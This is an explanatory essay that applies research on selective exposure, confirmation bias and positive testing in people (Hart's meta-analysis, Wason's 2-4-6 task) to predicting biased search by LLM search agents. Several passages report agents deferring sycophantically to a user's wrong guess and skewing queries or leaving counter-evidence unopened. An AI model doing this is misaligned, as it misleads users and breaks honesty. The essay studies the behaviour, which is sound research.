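# What research on selective exposure in people predicts about biased search by AI agents

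## What biased search is and where in a search it can occur

Selective exposure means choosing which information to see based on what one already believes, values or has done, such as when a voter reads only newspapers that back their own party. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, trace the term to research on public opinion in the 1940s. The subject became prominent in social psychology after 1957, when Leon Festinger made it part of his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and choices conflict. AI systems that search for information on a user's behalf now raise similar questions, because they also choose what to look for and what to read, and the user often sees little more than the answer.

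An example from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) makes these choices easy to follow. The researchers asked agents who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. They had invented this work, along with a small collection of documents, so that a model could not rely on memory. In one version, the user wrongly guesses that the author was Maren Corvane, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check. In the collection, three firsthand records from the time support Dagny Vantiel, three later documents support Corvane, and the rest concern other matters.

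### How a search agent works

A language model writes by continuing a text, called its context, which contains the developer's instructions, the user's question and the results of earlier steps. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from training, without looking anything up. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, chooses which results to open and answers from what it finds. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in general as models "autonomously using tools in a loop" (*Effective context engineering for AI agents*).

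In each turn of the loop, the model reads its context and writes either an answer or a request for a tool. If the request is a search, ordinary software runs the query and adds the results to the context, which the model then reads again. Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* gives an example. To find out when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born, the model writes the query "claude shannon birth date", gets a Wikipedia page back and answers with a citation. The other usual tool is a page reader, which takes the address of one document and returns its text. Claude's page reader accepts only addresses that came from the user or from earlier searches and page readings, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*.

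Tool calls take time and money, so developers set a budget. Xiao and Yu allowed eight calls on the Tannerholt question, counting both searches and page readings, and each search returned at most three documents. An agent could therefore read both sides, but not all of the 19 to 29 documents in each of their collections. The agents in *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) had a larger budget of up to 100 steps, with at most five results per search. A rule added partway through the project required a final answer once a run had filled 90 per cent of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic notes that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, so even an agent with a large window has to choose what to read.

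### One search, five stages

*Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that write whole reports, divides the work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. For locating a bias, it is more useful to divide the search into the five stages where a prior belief could influence a choice: forming a hypothesis, writing queries, choosing results to open, weighing their contents, and deciding to stop.

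In the Tannerholt case, Corvane's name is in the context before the agent does anything. A candidate answer put in the agent's instructions before it searches is a seeded hypothesis. Without one, the agent may form its own guess from parametric knowledge. Starting from a guess is not a fault, since a search needs some direction, but treating Corvane as the only candidate would be biased. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological literature, Nickerson (1998) points out that people who consider only one explanation cannot interpret any data as supporting another. At the extreme, an agent might treat the guess as settled and never search, since the model itself decides when to look things up. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude as searching for current prices and recent events but answering directly on established facts.

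Then the agent writes a query. "Tannerholt Meridian Tables author" leaves the answer open, but "Maren Corvane Tannerholt Meridian Tables" tilts the results towards documents that name Corvane, because a keyword search favours documents that share words with the query. In this example, the three records supporting Vantiel are the counter-evidence, meaning documents that oppose the hypothesis the agent starts with. A document is surfaced when it appears in the search results. If the queries were biased, counter-evidence would be surfaced less often than when the user offers no guess.

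The results page gives titles and short extracts, and the agent picks some documents to read in full. Only those count as opened. An agent biased at this stage would open the Corvane documents and skip the Vantiel ones, although both were on the page. This stage is the closest to the classic experiments, in which people choose articles from a list of titles, but the agent also sees extracts. As Xiao and Yu warn, an extract can reveal which side a document supports, so an agent may have seen the main claim of a document it leaves unopened.

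Even if the agent opens documents on both sides, it can explain away the firsthand records or hold them to a higher standard than the later ones. People do something similar even when their search is fair. In three experiments on consumer choices, Chaxel and colleagues found that people who leaned towards one option did not tend to look for reviews that favoured it before deciding, but they were biased towards that option when they evaluated the reviews they read.

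Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop searching. An agent biased toward Corvane would stop at the first document supporting Corvane but keep looking after the first one supporting Vantiel. Stopping is hard to interpret, though, because agents often stop for reasons that have little to do with evidence. In one experiment in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents worked with a source that kept failing. Those that knew they had eight actions typically answered at the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, agents typically answered at the sixteenth and succeeded no more often.

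If the agent answers "Corvane", the error could have arisen at any of these stages. In Xiao and Yu's tests, a wrong guess from the user lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. But Sol's searches mostly failed to return the counter-evidence, while Qwen3-Next's usually returned it but the model left it unopened. A correct answer doesn't show that the search was balanced either, since an agent can reach Vantiel through a lopsided search that happened to turn up one good record. Zhang and colleagues similarly complain that developers of research agents often score only the accuracy of the end result, which makes a bad plan hard to diagnose.

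The right fix depends on the stage at which the bias occurs. Telling an agent to weigh both sides carefully does little if its queries never found the other side. The experiments in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) showed this limit, since control at the answering step could not repair retrieval that had taken a wrong path.

Locating the fault takes a log of every query, results page and opening, plus a comparison run in which the user offers no guess. Even then the stages need separating, because each inherits the losses of the one before:

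share of runs that open counter-evidence = share that surface it × share of those that go on to open it

Suppose counter-evidence appears in the search results in 80 of 100 runs without the guess and in 40 of 100 with it, and the agent opens some whenever it appears. The number of runs in which the agent opens counter-evidence then falls by half. The whole drop comes from the queries, because the way the agent chooses among results hasn't changed.

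### Congeniality bias, positive testing and sycophancy

The term "confirmation bias", which researchers apply to many kinds of behaviour, is best kept for the tendencies to seek, read or weigh evidence in favour of a belief already held. Congeniality bias is one of these tendencies. It means choosing more information that supports one's view than information that challenges it when both are available. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) pooled the experiments on people and found a moderate congeniality bias, with an effect size d of 0.36. (The measure d expresses a difference in standard deviations; 0 means no bias, and a positive value means a preference for agreeable information.) Selective exposure means choosing information based on one's own view, so it also includes choosing opposing information, as when someone seeks out opponents' articles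 to prepare for a debate.

Positive testing, by contrast, means testing a hypothesis by examining cases where it predicts a "yes". In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias was really this strategy. They included people's behaviour in Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, where people try to discover a rule about number triples. The strategy is often a good one. Searching for Corvane together with the Tannerholt tables is a positive test, and it can refute the guess, because it may turn up a record that Corvane only printed them.

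Positive tests can miss the error when a hypothesis is true but too narrow. If Corvane and Vantiel had written the tables together, repeated searches on Corvane's name could confirm Corvane's authorship without ever bringing up Vantiel. If the hypothesis is too broad, only positive tests can expose the error. So a query containing the suspected answer is weak evidence of bias. In practice, positive testing and bias are not always easy to tell apart. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) count language models' use of mostly positive tests as confirmation bias, while acknowledging Klayman and Ha's objection. They argue that the rules they set the models to find are generally broad, so positive tests seldom expose a wrong guess.

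Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's view, whatever the evidence. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the word only when the user gives a cue, the response goes along with it, and independent judgement or proper correction is lost as a result. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy by a comparison, which is easier to test. A model is sycophantic if the user's statement changed its answer, so a model that would have answered "Corvane" anyway is not sycophantic when it agrees with a user who believes in Corvane. An agent could therefore search well, open all six relevant documents and still defer to the user in its final answer. The tendency to agree could also shape its queries from the start, and the record of the search would then look just like confirmation bias.

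That overlap is a problem for experiments that plant a guess through the user. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that the effects in their own experiments fit confirmation bias, trust in the user and sycophancy equally well. Trust can be reasonable, since a user's half-memory of a name is weak evidence for it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often shifted towards an asserted answer whether or not it was presented as the user's own belief, and that when an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, they more often agreed with the source. Some apparent sycophancy may therefore be a general tendency to adopt whatever the context asserts.

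### What could produce a biased search

The oldest explanation, Festinger's, is that people who have committed to a view gather support for it and neglect other evidence to escape the discomfort of dissonance. Hart and colleagues contrast defence motivation, the wish to protect an existing attitude, belief or decision from challenge, with accuracy motivation, the wish to reach a correct conclusion. To have the mechanism Festinger describes, an agent would need a view of its own and some internal state that counter-evidence worsens and avoiding it relieves. A one-sided search does not show that an agent meets this demanding requirement.

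Nickerson observes that people also search one-sidedly on questions in which they have no stake. Positive testing can explain this without assuming that they feel any discomfort. An agent would need only a habit of basing its next query on its current guess, so this explanation assumes less about the agent than the others that place the cause inside it.

A search may also become biased because sources that agree with the searcher seem better. Chaxel and colleagues describe a proposal by the psychologists Fischer and Greitemeyer that people trying to pick the best information may take agreement with their tentative decision as a sign of quality. If so, a stronger wish for accuracy would make their search more one-sided. For the same thing to happen in an AI agent, the agent would have to judge the quality of sources and rate a source more highly when it agreed with the agent's current answer.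 Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) argue in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models favour information from some named publishers, journals and platforms over others. A fixed preference like this meets only the first condition, since it need not change with the agent's answer.

Past choices may also bias search. People become more attached to a view after they have chosen it freely, spent effort on it or defended it to others, and Hart and colleagues treat such commitment as a source of defence motivation. For this to happen in an agent, its earlier steps would have to remain in its context and make it more likely to continue in the same direction, beyond the effect of any information they contain. The steps usually do remain in context, but experiments need to test whether it matters that they were the agent's own, or whether any text with the same content would have the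 same effect.

The remaining explanation is that the cause lies outside the searcher. Freedman and Sears reviewed the early experiments in 1965 and concluded that people in everyday life see mostly agreeable information because their surroundings supply mostly that, a pattern known as de facto selective exposure. When experimenters let people choose freely in the laboratory, the results contradicted the supposed preference for agreeable information as often as they supported it. An agent with no such preference could show the same pattern if its document collection or search engine supplied only one side. But an agent partly makes its own surroundings, since every query determines what the next page of results contains. Xiao and Yu's collection has three documents for each candidate, so the supply was balanced, but the agent's own wording could still have produced a lopsided results page.

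## People choosing between agreeing and disagreeing articles

Psychologists measure selective exposure with a standard experiment. A participant first takes a position by stating an existing attitude, such as a view on abortion, reporting a habit, such as smoking, or making a decision during the study, such as whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty. The experimenter then offers more reading on the same subject, usually as a list of titles or abstracts. Typically, half of them support the participant's position and half oppose it. The experimenter records which ones the participant picks.

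Hart and colleagues describe a simple version from 1961. Mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, and could then hear a speech for either view. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their own view.

To measure bias, an experiment has to offer people both sides. Richard Nixon's supporters, for example, might have paid less attention than other voters to information against him only because they paid less attention to the news in general. Hart and colleagues therefore left out studies that offered only one side. They also left out studies of positive testing.

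Even a well-run experiment of this kind cannot separate liking agreement from avoiding challenge, because its score is the difference between agreeing and disagreeing picks. Outside the laboratory, people can favour agreement without avoiding challenge. In *A Turn Toward Avoidance?*, Garrett, Carnahan and Lynch (2011) analysed national surveys of Americans from 2004 to 2008 and found that people who made more use of political sources on their own side also made more use of sources that challenged them.

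### Dissonance theory and its critics

Dissonance could bias what someone reads after they choose between two job offers. They still know the good points of the job they refused and the drawbacks of the one they took, which causes discomfort. Reading in favour of the chosen job relieves that discomfort, and reading against it makes it worse. On Festinger's account, the bias therefore begins once a person has committed to something, and it should grow with anything that makes being wrong more painful.

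The early evidence was poor. Freedman and Sears's negative verdict of 1965 rested on only 14 research reports, though Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) still quote it in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*. Sears and Freedman (1967) returned to the topic in *Selective Exposure to Information*. They treated the match between people's views and the messages that reach them as separate from the question of whether people prefer supportive messages.

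People can end up with information that matches their views without preferring it, either because of their surroundings (de facto selectivity) or because of habits formed for unrelated reasons. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, argue that partisan channels' nonpolitical appeal draws in viewers who do not fully share the channels' slant. Surroundings and preference can also work together, and *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) treats segregation and people's own selectivity as joint causes of polarised views.

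Dissonance theory regained support in the mid-1980s, when the psychologists John Cotton and Dieter Frey reviewed 29 and 34 reports respectively. Both concluded that people prefer agreeable information under some conditions, such as when they are highly committed to their view. They also noted that experiments have to control for people's preferences for new and useful information. If the opposing articles are newer to participants or more useful than the agreeing ones, those preferences can hide or even reverse a congeniality bias.

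### The size of the preference

Hart and colleagues replaced these verbal reviews with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results. They searched the literature up to February 2008 and found 67 reports containing 91 studies, with 300 separate groups of participants and just under 8,000 people in all. The average effect was d = 0.36, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.39.

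That figure comes from a fixed-effects calculation, which assumes that all the groups share one true effect and gives large groups more weight. A random-effects calculation allows the true effect to differ from study to study. It gave 0.38, with a wider interval of 0.32 to 0.44.

To turn d into something easier to picture, take an experiment in which each person may choose only one article. The odds of an agreeing choice are the share of people who choose the agreeing article divided by the share who choose the opposing one. Hart and colleagues converted odds to d by taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 1.81, which is roughly the standard deviation of the bell-shaped logistic curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no choices. Running the conversion backwards gives

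odds = exp(1.81 × d) = exp(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92

People choose about two agreeing articles for each disagreeing one. Out of 100 people, about 66 would choose the agreeing article, compared with 50 if they had no bias.

The "two to one" interpretation is exact only when choosing one article means giving up the other. In many experiments people could choose as many articles as they liked, and 1.92 is then the odds of choosing an agreeing article divided by the odds of choosing an opposing one. Suppose people are offered equal numbers of agreeing and opposing articles, and choose 80 per cent of the agreeing ones and 68 per cent of the opposing ones. The odds are 4 and about 2.1, so their ratio is about 1.9, but people choose only 1.2 agreeing articles for each opposing one. The same d can therefore describe a lopsided reading list or a nearly balanced one, depending on how much people read. This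 matters for agents because they may open two documents on one question and twenty on another.

Results also varied widely around the average. Single groups ranged from d = −1.50 to d = 3.32, and about 80 of the 300 leaned towards opposing information. The statistic that measures this scatter was 1,355, whereas sampling error alone would put it near 299. By the usual formula, (1,355 − 299) / 1,355, about 78 per cent of the variation comes from real differences between groups. The average is therefore a poor guide to a new setting, and the conditions that raise or lower the effect are more useful for thinking about agents.

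An earlier meta-analysis, *Selective Exposure and Dissonance after Decisions* (D'Alessio and Allen, 2002), found a similar average. It pooled 16 studies from 1956 to 1996, with 1,922 participants, and found a correlation of r = 0.22 between dissonance and selective exposure, or a d of about 0.45. Hart and colleagues seem to have overlooked it, since they describe all previous reviews as qualitative. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but the two analyses are not independent evidence because they cover many of the same decades of research.

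### When the preference grows, vanishes or reverses

Hart and colleagues coded each group for conditions that should, in theory, strengthen defence motivation or accuracy motivation. They ran each comparison twice, once with all 300 groups and once with only the studies that varied the condition in question. Using all the groups provides more data, but a study about abortion differs from a study about hiring a manager in many ways besides how much people care. The narrower comparison removes much of this problem but leaves far fewer groups. The table below gives the values of d, and its last column lists the comparisons that remained statistically significant under random effects.

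| Condition | All groups | Only studies that varied it | Significant under random effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue touches the person's values: yes / no | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.33 | In both versions |
| Quality of agreeing information: high / low | 0.41 / 0.00 | 0.55 / −0.01 | In both versions |
| Quality of opposing information: high / low | 0.40 / 0.01 | 0.38 / 0.13 | With all groups only |
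| Confidence in one's view: high / low | 0.23 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.53 | Borderline in both |
| Closed-mindedness: high / low | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.11 | In the narrower version only |
| Before choosing, people met: support / neither side or both equally | 0.16 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.15 | In neither version |
| Personal outcome at stake: yes / no | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.22 / 0.28 | With all groups only |
| More useful for the task: agreeing / equal / opposing | 0.54 / 0.38 / −0.39 | 0.54 / 0.19 / −0.39 | In both versions |

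The random-effects results are the better guide to how a different kind of searcher will behave, because they allow for unexplained differences between studies. Hart and colleagues preferred fixed effects for their greater statistical power, but with this much real variation between studies, that power comes partly from ignoring the variation.

There is solid evidence that people favour agreeing information about twice as strongly on issues tied to their enduring values, such as abortion and euthanasia, as on other issues. The evidence also supports a stronger preference among more committed people. In studies that varied commitment, the effect size (d) was 0.43 for people with high commitment, 0.24 for moderate and 0.15 for low.

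Dissonance theory predicts that people will avoid strong arguments against their views more than weak ones, because strong arguments are more threatening. People who simply wanted the best information would do the reverse. In a 1969 experiment by Aaron Lowin, people offered material from experts favoured their own side (d of 0.52 and 0.64 in two groups), while those offered material from novices favoured the other side (−0.50 and −0.18), apparently because it looked easy to refute.

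In a 1981 experiment, Frey varied the quality of agreeing and opposing information separately, after participants had decided whether to extend a store manager's contract. When both sides came from competent sources, participants preferred agreeing information (d = 0.58). The preference was slightly stronger when only the agreeing sources were competent (d = 0.69) and disappeared when only the opposing sources were (d = −0.01). So people stopped favoring their own side when its sources were weaker, but they didn't come to prefer the opposing side. Across the full set of studies, the quality of the two sides was almost perfectly correlated (0.96), so only experiments like Frey's can separate their effects.

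Less confident people showed more bias, which fits the idea that they feel less able to handle a challenge to their views. However, earlier reviewers found no link, and the result is only borderline in a random-effects analysis. The evidence that prior support reduces bias is weaker still. Bias appeared to fall from 0.38 to 0.16 when people first read something they agreed with, but the difference disappeared in the studies that varied what people read first.

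The usefulness of the information for a task changed people's preference for agreeing articles the most, and was the only factor that clearly reversed it. Experimenters varied usefulness by giving people a task that drew on what they read. When agreeing information was more useful, for instance because people had to write in support of their own view, d was 0.54. When opposing information was more useful, d was −0.39, which converts to about two opposing articles for every agreeing one.

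That −0.39 comes from only 11 groups in five reports, and the groups had different tasks. Five were preparing for a debate, where knowing the opponent's arguments helps with a rebuttal. Their results were −0.55, 0.23, 0.47, −0.29 and −0.27, a simple average of about −0.08. So preparing for a debate removed the usual bias but did not reliably reverse it.

The strongest reversals came from a 1973 experiment by Hillis and Crano, in which people prepared to argue an assigned side of the abortion debate. For the most part, they collected material for the side they had to argue, whatever they believed. Participants whose assigned side matched their own scored between 0.73 and 1.12, where a positive score means they favoured material supporting their own view. Participants who opposed abortion rights but had to argue for them scored 0.00 and −0.51. Supporters who had to argue against them scored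 −1.26, whether or not they felt strongly.

A stake in the outcome had a different effect from a task. Some experimenters offered people a prize for a correct decision, or told them that their choice would have real consequences. This did not reduce the bias, although it should have done so by strengthening people's motivation to be accurate. In the random-effects analysis of all groups, the bias was, if anything, larger when people had something at stake (0.48, against 0.33 when they did not). That difference disappeared once Hart and colleagues took account of how closely the issue related to people's values.

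The bias also tended to be larger when people had more items to choose from, and in several experiments it grew when they could take only a few. Search agents constantly face both conditions. In one of several 2005 studies by Peter Fischer and colleagues, people with no limit on their reading slightly preferred opposing information (d = −0.20), while people with an upper limit preferred agreeing information (d = 1.00). Hart and colleagues did not analyse limits as a separate condition, so the evidence on limits comes mainly from one research group.

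### How well the evidence holds up

The experiments are old, with a median publication year of 1981. The most common design offered two agreeing and two opposing items, very unlike a modern search engine. University students made up 84 per cent of the samples, and 86 per cent of the research took place in a laboratory. The student samples may have led Hart and colleagues to underestimate the bias, which was 0.35 among university students and 0.66 in the 13 groups drawn from other or mixed populations. Some newer studies are closer to ordinary searching. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022), a preregistered study of health information, gave 763 people invented feedback about their risk of heart disease and had them choose what to read from a mock page of Google results.

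Publication bias is harder to assess. If journals accept striking results and reject null ones, a meta-analysis of published studies will overestimate the effect. Hart and colleagues saw no sign of this in the shape of two plots, but such plots are a weak test when true effects differ as much as they do here. Dissertations and theses reported much larger effects (1.00) than journal articles (0.35), which is, if anything, the opposite of what publication bias would produce. But only seven groups came from dissertations and theses, and 93 per cent came from journals.

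Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis that corrects the 0.36 for publication bias, and Wimmer and colleagues still rely on the 2009 analysis as the main summary of the field. The nearest later meta-analysis, *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (2018), found a robust partisan bias among both liberals and conservatives (r = 0.245), but it covers partisan bias in general rather than people's choice of articles.

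The congeniality bias may be smaller than published studies suggest. *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* describes replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals, in which the effects were on average half their original size. If the congeniality bias shrank by the same proportion, d would be 0.18 and about 58 people in 100 would choose the agreeing article. This is only an illustration, because most of the 100 studies did not concern selective exposure.

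Direct evidence comes from an online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research. In 2008 Fischer and colleagues reported that people offered ten pieces of information favoured their own side, while people offered two tended to favour the opposing side. FORRT's *Selective exposure and information quantity* records one successful replication of this work and one failure. A 2005 study found that thoughts of death made authoritarian people more selective, but FORRT's *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information* records that a 2024 follow-up did not find the expected effect of threat. FORRT's *Self-regulation and selective exposure* records a failure to replicate the claim that depleted self-control increases the bias. All three original studies concerned what makes the bias stronger or weaker, so the failures cast more doubt on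 those claims than on the basic preference for agreeing information.

The basic preference does appear in large recent samples. In *Can Fictional Stories Beat the Congeniality Bias?*, Appel, Gabel and colleagues asked 1,326 people how much they wanted to read stories about refugees, and 1,316 people about stories on religious faith. People preferred stories that matched their attitudes, whether the researchers described them as fiction or journalism, but only when the stories portrayed refugees or faith positively. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that negative stories may be especially novel or informative to people who disagree with them, which could cancel the bias. If so, the result fits the older finding that people will read opposing views when they have a use for them.

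People may also find disagreement useful when they can reply to it. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (2023) reports three experiments in which a total of 320 German students could reply to comments in a discussion forum. Participants were more likely to reply to a comment the more it conflicted with their attitude. Choosing what to answer differs from choosing what to read, but the direction of the bias again depended on what people could do with the material.

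Chaxel and colleagues found little selective exposure before a decision, and they point out that researchers have traditionally treated it as something that happens afterward. A search agent, however, usually looks things up before it answers. The classic experiments are therefore more relevant to agents that are given a hypothesis at the start or settle on an answer early than to agents that begin with an open question.

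### Predictions for search agents

*CoBRA* (2025), a method for building social agents with a chosen level of cognitive bias, adapts the choice between agreeing and disagreeing information for language models. The model answers multiple-choice questions about its information-gathering preferences on a five-point scale. This format makes the test easy to repeat, but it measures stated preferences rather than actual searches. In people, Hart and colleagues found a larger effect when participants chose what to receive (d = 0.41) than when they rated how much they wanted to see each item (d = 0.26). The predictions below therefore concern what an agent searches for and opens.

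The main prediction is that an agent's task should affect its bias most. An agent that has to find the right answer should show little bias, and one that has to argue a side should show a lot. In people, usefulness for the task had the largest effect, and that effect held in every version of the analysis. It also depends least on human psychology, since an agent can prefer documents that help with its instructions without feeling pride or discomfort. If the agent behaves like Hillis and Crano's participants, it should gather evidence for whichever side its instructions assign, even one it would reject if asked directly.

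The "little bias" part of this prediction is less certain than the other. People still favoured their own side when both kinds of information were equally useful (0.38 across all groups, 0.19 in the narrower set). Expecting less bias from an agent assumes that defence motivation caused the remaining bias in people and that agents lack it. Xiao and Yu's results cast doubt on this assumption for some models. Their agents had a factual question to answer, yet a wrong guess from the user had an error effect of 43.5 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and no detectable effect in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, trust in the user or sycophancy could also explain Luna's result.

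The other human findings lead to predictions of varying strength:

- An agent should search more one-sidedly on moral and political questions than on neutral ones, if it has anything like values to defend. An equal bias on abortion and on the authorship of an old book would suggest that defence motivation has no counterpart in the agent. The test needs equal numbers of documents on each side.

- When documents come from weak sources, the bias should disappear. An agent that cares only about quality should go further and choose expert documents from either side, which people did not do. Frey's method of varying each side's quality separately would show the difference.

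- An agent should be more biased when it is less sure of its starting answer. This is a weak prediction, because the human result is borderline and the opposite is easy to imagine: a model with a strong answer from parametric knowledge might see no reason to look for alternatives.

- Commitment should increase the bias, so an agent that has already defended an answer should favour it more than one that has merely received it as a suggestion. Prior support gives no such guidance. The human evidence is too inconsistent to say whether an agent that has just read an agreeable document will become more or less willing to open an opposing one.

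- Telling an agent that the answer is important should do little. Stakes did not reliably make people's choices more balanced, so an instruction about importance should have less effect than one that makes opposing evidence useful, such as a request for the best case against the current answer.

- A tight limit on how many documents an agent can open should make its choices more one-sided, and so should a longer results page. Both predictions rest on thin evidence, but they are cheap to check, since developers already set these numbers.

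## Testing a guess: the 2-4-6 task in people and in language models

People in the article-choice experiments had an attitude or a decision to protect, and they could usually tell from the titles which articles supported it. A search agent often starts with a tentative answer but no list of arguments for and against it, so it has to think up its own checks. It may also have no stake in the answer. The human experiment closest to this situation is the 2-4-6 task, which involves no attitudes.

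### Wason's experiment

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers and the reason for choosing each set, and Wason said whether the set fitted. He asked the students to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they continued until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

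The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first guessed a narrower rule. One 19-year-old tried 1, 3, 5, then 16, 18, 20, then 99, 101, 103. All three sets fitted the rule, so she announced that the rule was to keep adding two. When Wason rejected this, she tried more sets of evenly spaced numbers and announced twice, in different words, that the numbers had to be evenly spaced. She gave up after 45 minutes.

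Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. By the end, 21 had found the correct rule. Wason also counted how often the students' triples were compatible or incompatible with the reasons they had written down. The ratio of incompatible to compatible triples averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more triples before announcing a rule, an average of eight against 3.7 for the others. After Wason had rejected a rule, the student's next triple still fitted that rule in just over half of cases.

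Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a situation doesn't look scientific. He also considered a kinder explanation, that students familiar with number-series puzzles had assumed only one rule could fit. Ten of the 13 students who announced a single wrong rule gave the correct rule on their next attempt, as one would expect if being told they were wrong had corrected that assumption.

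The ratio is a rough measure because Wason compared each reason with every later triple, as well as with the triple it was written for. A student who kept changing ideas would therefore score highly without ever trying to refute the current one. The first successful student he quotes did roughly this. She moved from even numbers increasing by two, to even numbers in ascending order, and then to ascending numbers of any kind. Each of her nine triples fitted the reason beside it, so all nine were positive tests of her idea at the time. She succeeded because she tried many ideas, and a triple that fitted a new idea could rule out an old one. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* makes the general point that people can solve the task without setting out to disconfirm their hypothesis.

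### When a positive test can refute a guess

Klayman and Ha analyzed what a positive test can and cannot reveal. They treated the guess and the true rule as two sets of cases. A positive test checks a case inside the guessed set, and it refutes the guess if the case doesn't fit the true rule. A negative test checks a case outside the guessed set, and it refutes the guess if the case does fit the rule. Any other result is consistent with the guess but doesn't prove it.

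How the two sets overlap determines which of these results can occur. The table shows the possibilities for someone who has seen 2, 4, 6 and guesses "increasing by two".

| True rule | Relation of guess to truth | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Guess lies inside truth | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits the rule |
| Three even numbers | Partial overlap | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
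| Consecutive even numbers | Truth lies inside guess | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
| Increasing by two | Identical | No | No |

If the guess and the true rule had no cases in common, every positive test would refute the guess. In this task they always share at least one case, because 2, 4, 6 fits both.

Wason's task belongs in the first row. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and tries only triples that increase by two will always hear "yes". Wason designed it that way to expose the danger of relying on confirming evidence. But a person with a guess doesn't normally know which row describes their situation, so it is more useful to ask which kind of test is more likely to catch a mistake.

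Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 50 fit the guess, 50 fit the true rule, and 30 fit both. Of the 50 cases that fit the guess, 20 do not fit the true rule, so a randomly chosen positive test refutes the guess 40 per cent of the time. Of the 950 cases that do not fit the guess, 20 fit the true rule, so a randomly chosen negative test refutes the guess about 2 per cent of the time. Negative tests refute the guess less often because the same number of mistakes is spread over far more cases.

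When the guess and the truth each cover a share p of all cases, the general relation is

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.05 the multiplier is 19, which matches the count above. The multiplier is greater than one whenever p is below a half, so positive testing is the better policy when the truth covers fewer than half of the cases and the guess is about the right size. It is still better if the guess is somewhat too big, as long as the guess also covers fewer than half. If the guess is too small, whether positive testing is better depends on the details.

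Klayman and Ha think these conditions are common, because people usually want to explain something fairly rare, such as a disease. Few people would look for the causes of a rare disease by examining those they believe to be at no risk. Even in Wason's task, the true rule, increasing numbers, fits only about one triple in six. Positive testing fails there because the guess is much too narrow. If 167 of 1,000 triples are increasing and the guess covers 50 of those, none of the 50 possible positive tests would refute the guess, but 117 of the 950 possible negative tests would, or about 12 per cent.

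These figures assume that the tester picks cases at random, and a thoughtful tester can do better. The triple 2, 4, 7 keeps the increasing order and breaks only the equal spacing, so it is far more likely to be informative than three random numbers. The tester may also care more about one kind of mistake than another. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check on those judged competent, which is a positive test, while a doctor trying to contain an infectious disease should recheck the people who tested negative.

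Feedback is also less reliable outside the laboratory, so a single contrary result may be an error. Klayman and Ha show that this barely changes how the two kinds of test compare. Even the best possible guess would have some error rate, and the tester should choose the kind of test whose chance of a contrary result is furthest above it. Search agents face the same problem, because one document that contradicts a guess is seldom as conclusive as the experimenter's "no" in Wason's task.

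### Choosing questions for a stranger

Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, found a similar pattern when people tested a guess about another person. Women students at the University of Minnesota prepared to interview someone. Some had to find out whether she was an extravert, and others whether she was an introvert. They chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Of the 26, 11 were questions one would normally ask a known extravert, such as what she would do to liven up a party. Ten suited a known introvert, such as what she disliked about loud parties, and five were neutral. Each group chose more of the questions that suited the trait it was testing for.

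Some students heard that a personality test had identified the woman as an extravert or introvert, while others had no reason to think the description fitted her. Both groups chose similar questions, so their choices did not depend on believing the hypothesis. In another experiment, Snyder and Swann told some students that only 7 of the 30 women in the interviewee's sorority were extraverts, and others that 23 were. The students understood the difference, but it did not change their questions. A $25 prize for the most informative set of questions also made no detectable difference, much like the stakes in the article-choice experiments.

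The questions also influenced the evidence, since anyone can describe livening up a party if the question assumes that they do. In one experiment, 40 students carried out the interviews, and judges who didn't know the hypotheses listened to recordings of only the answers. They rated women who had been interviewed to test for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than women who had been interviewed to test for introversion.

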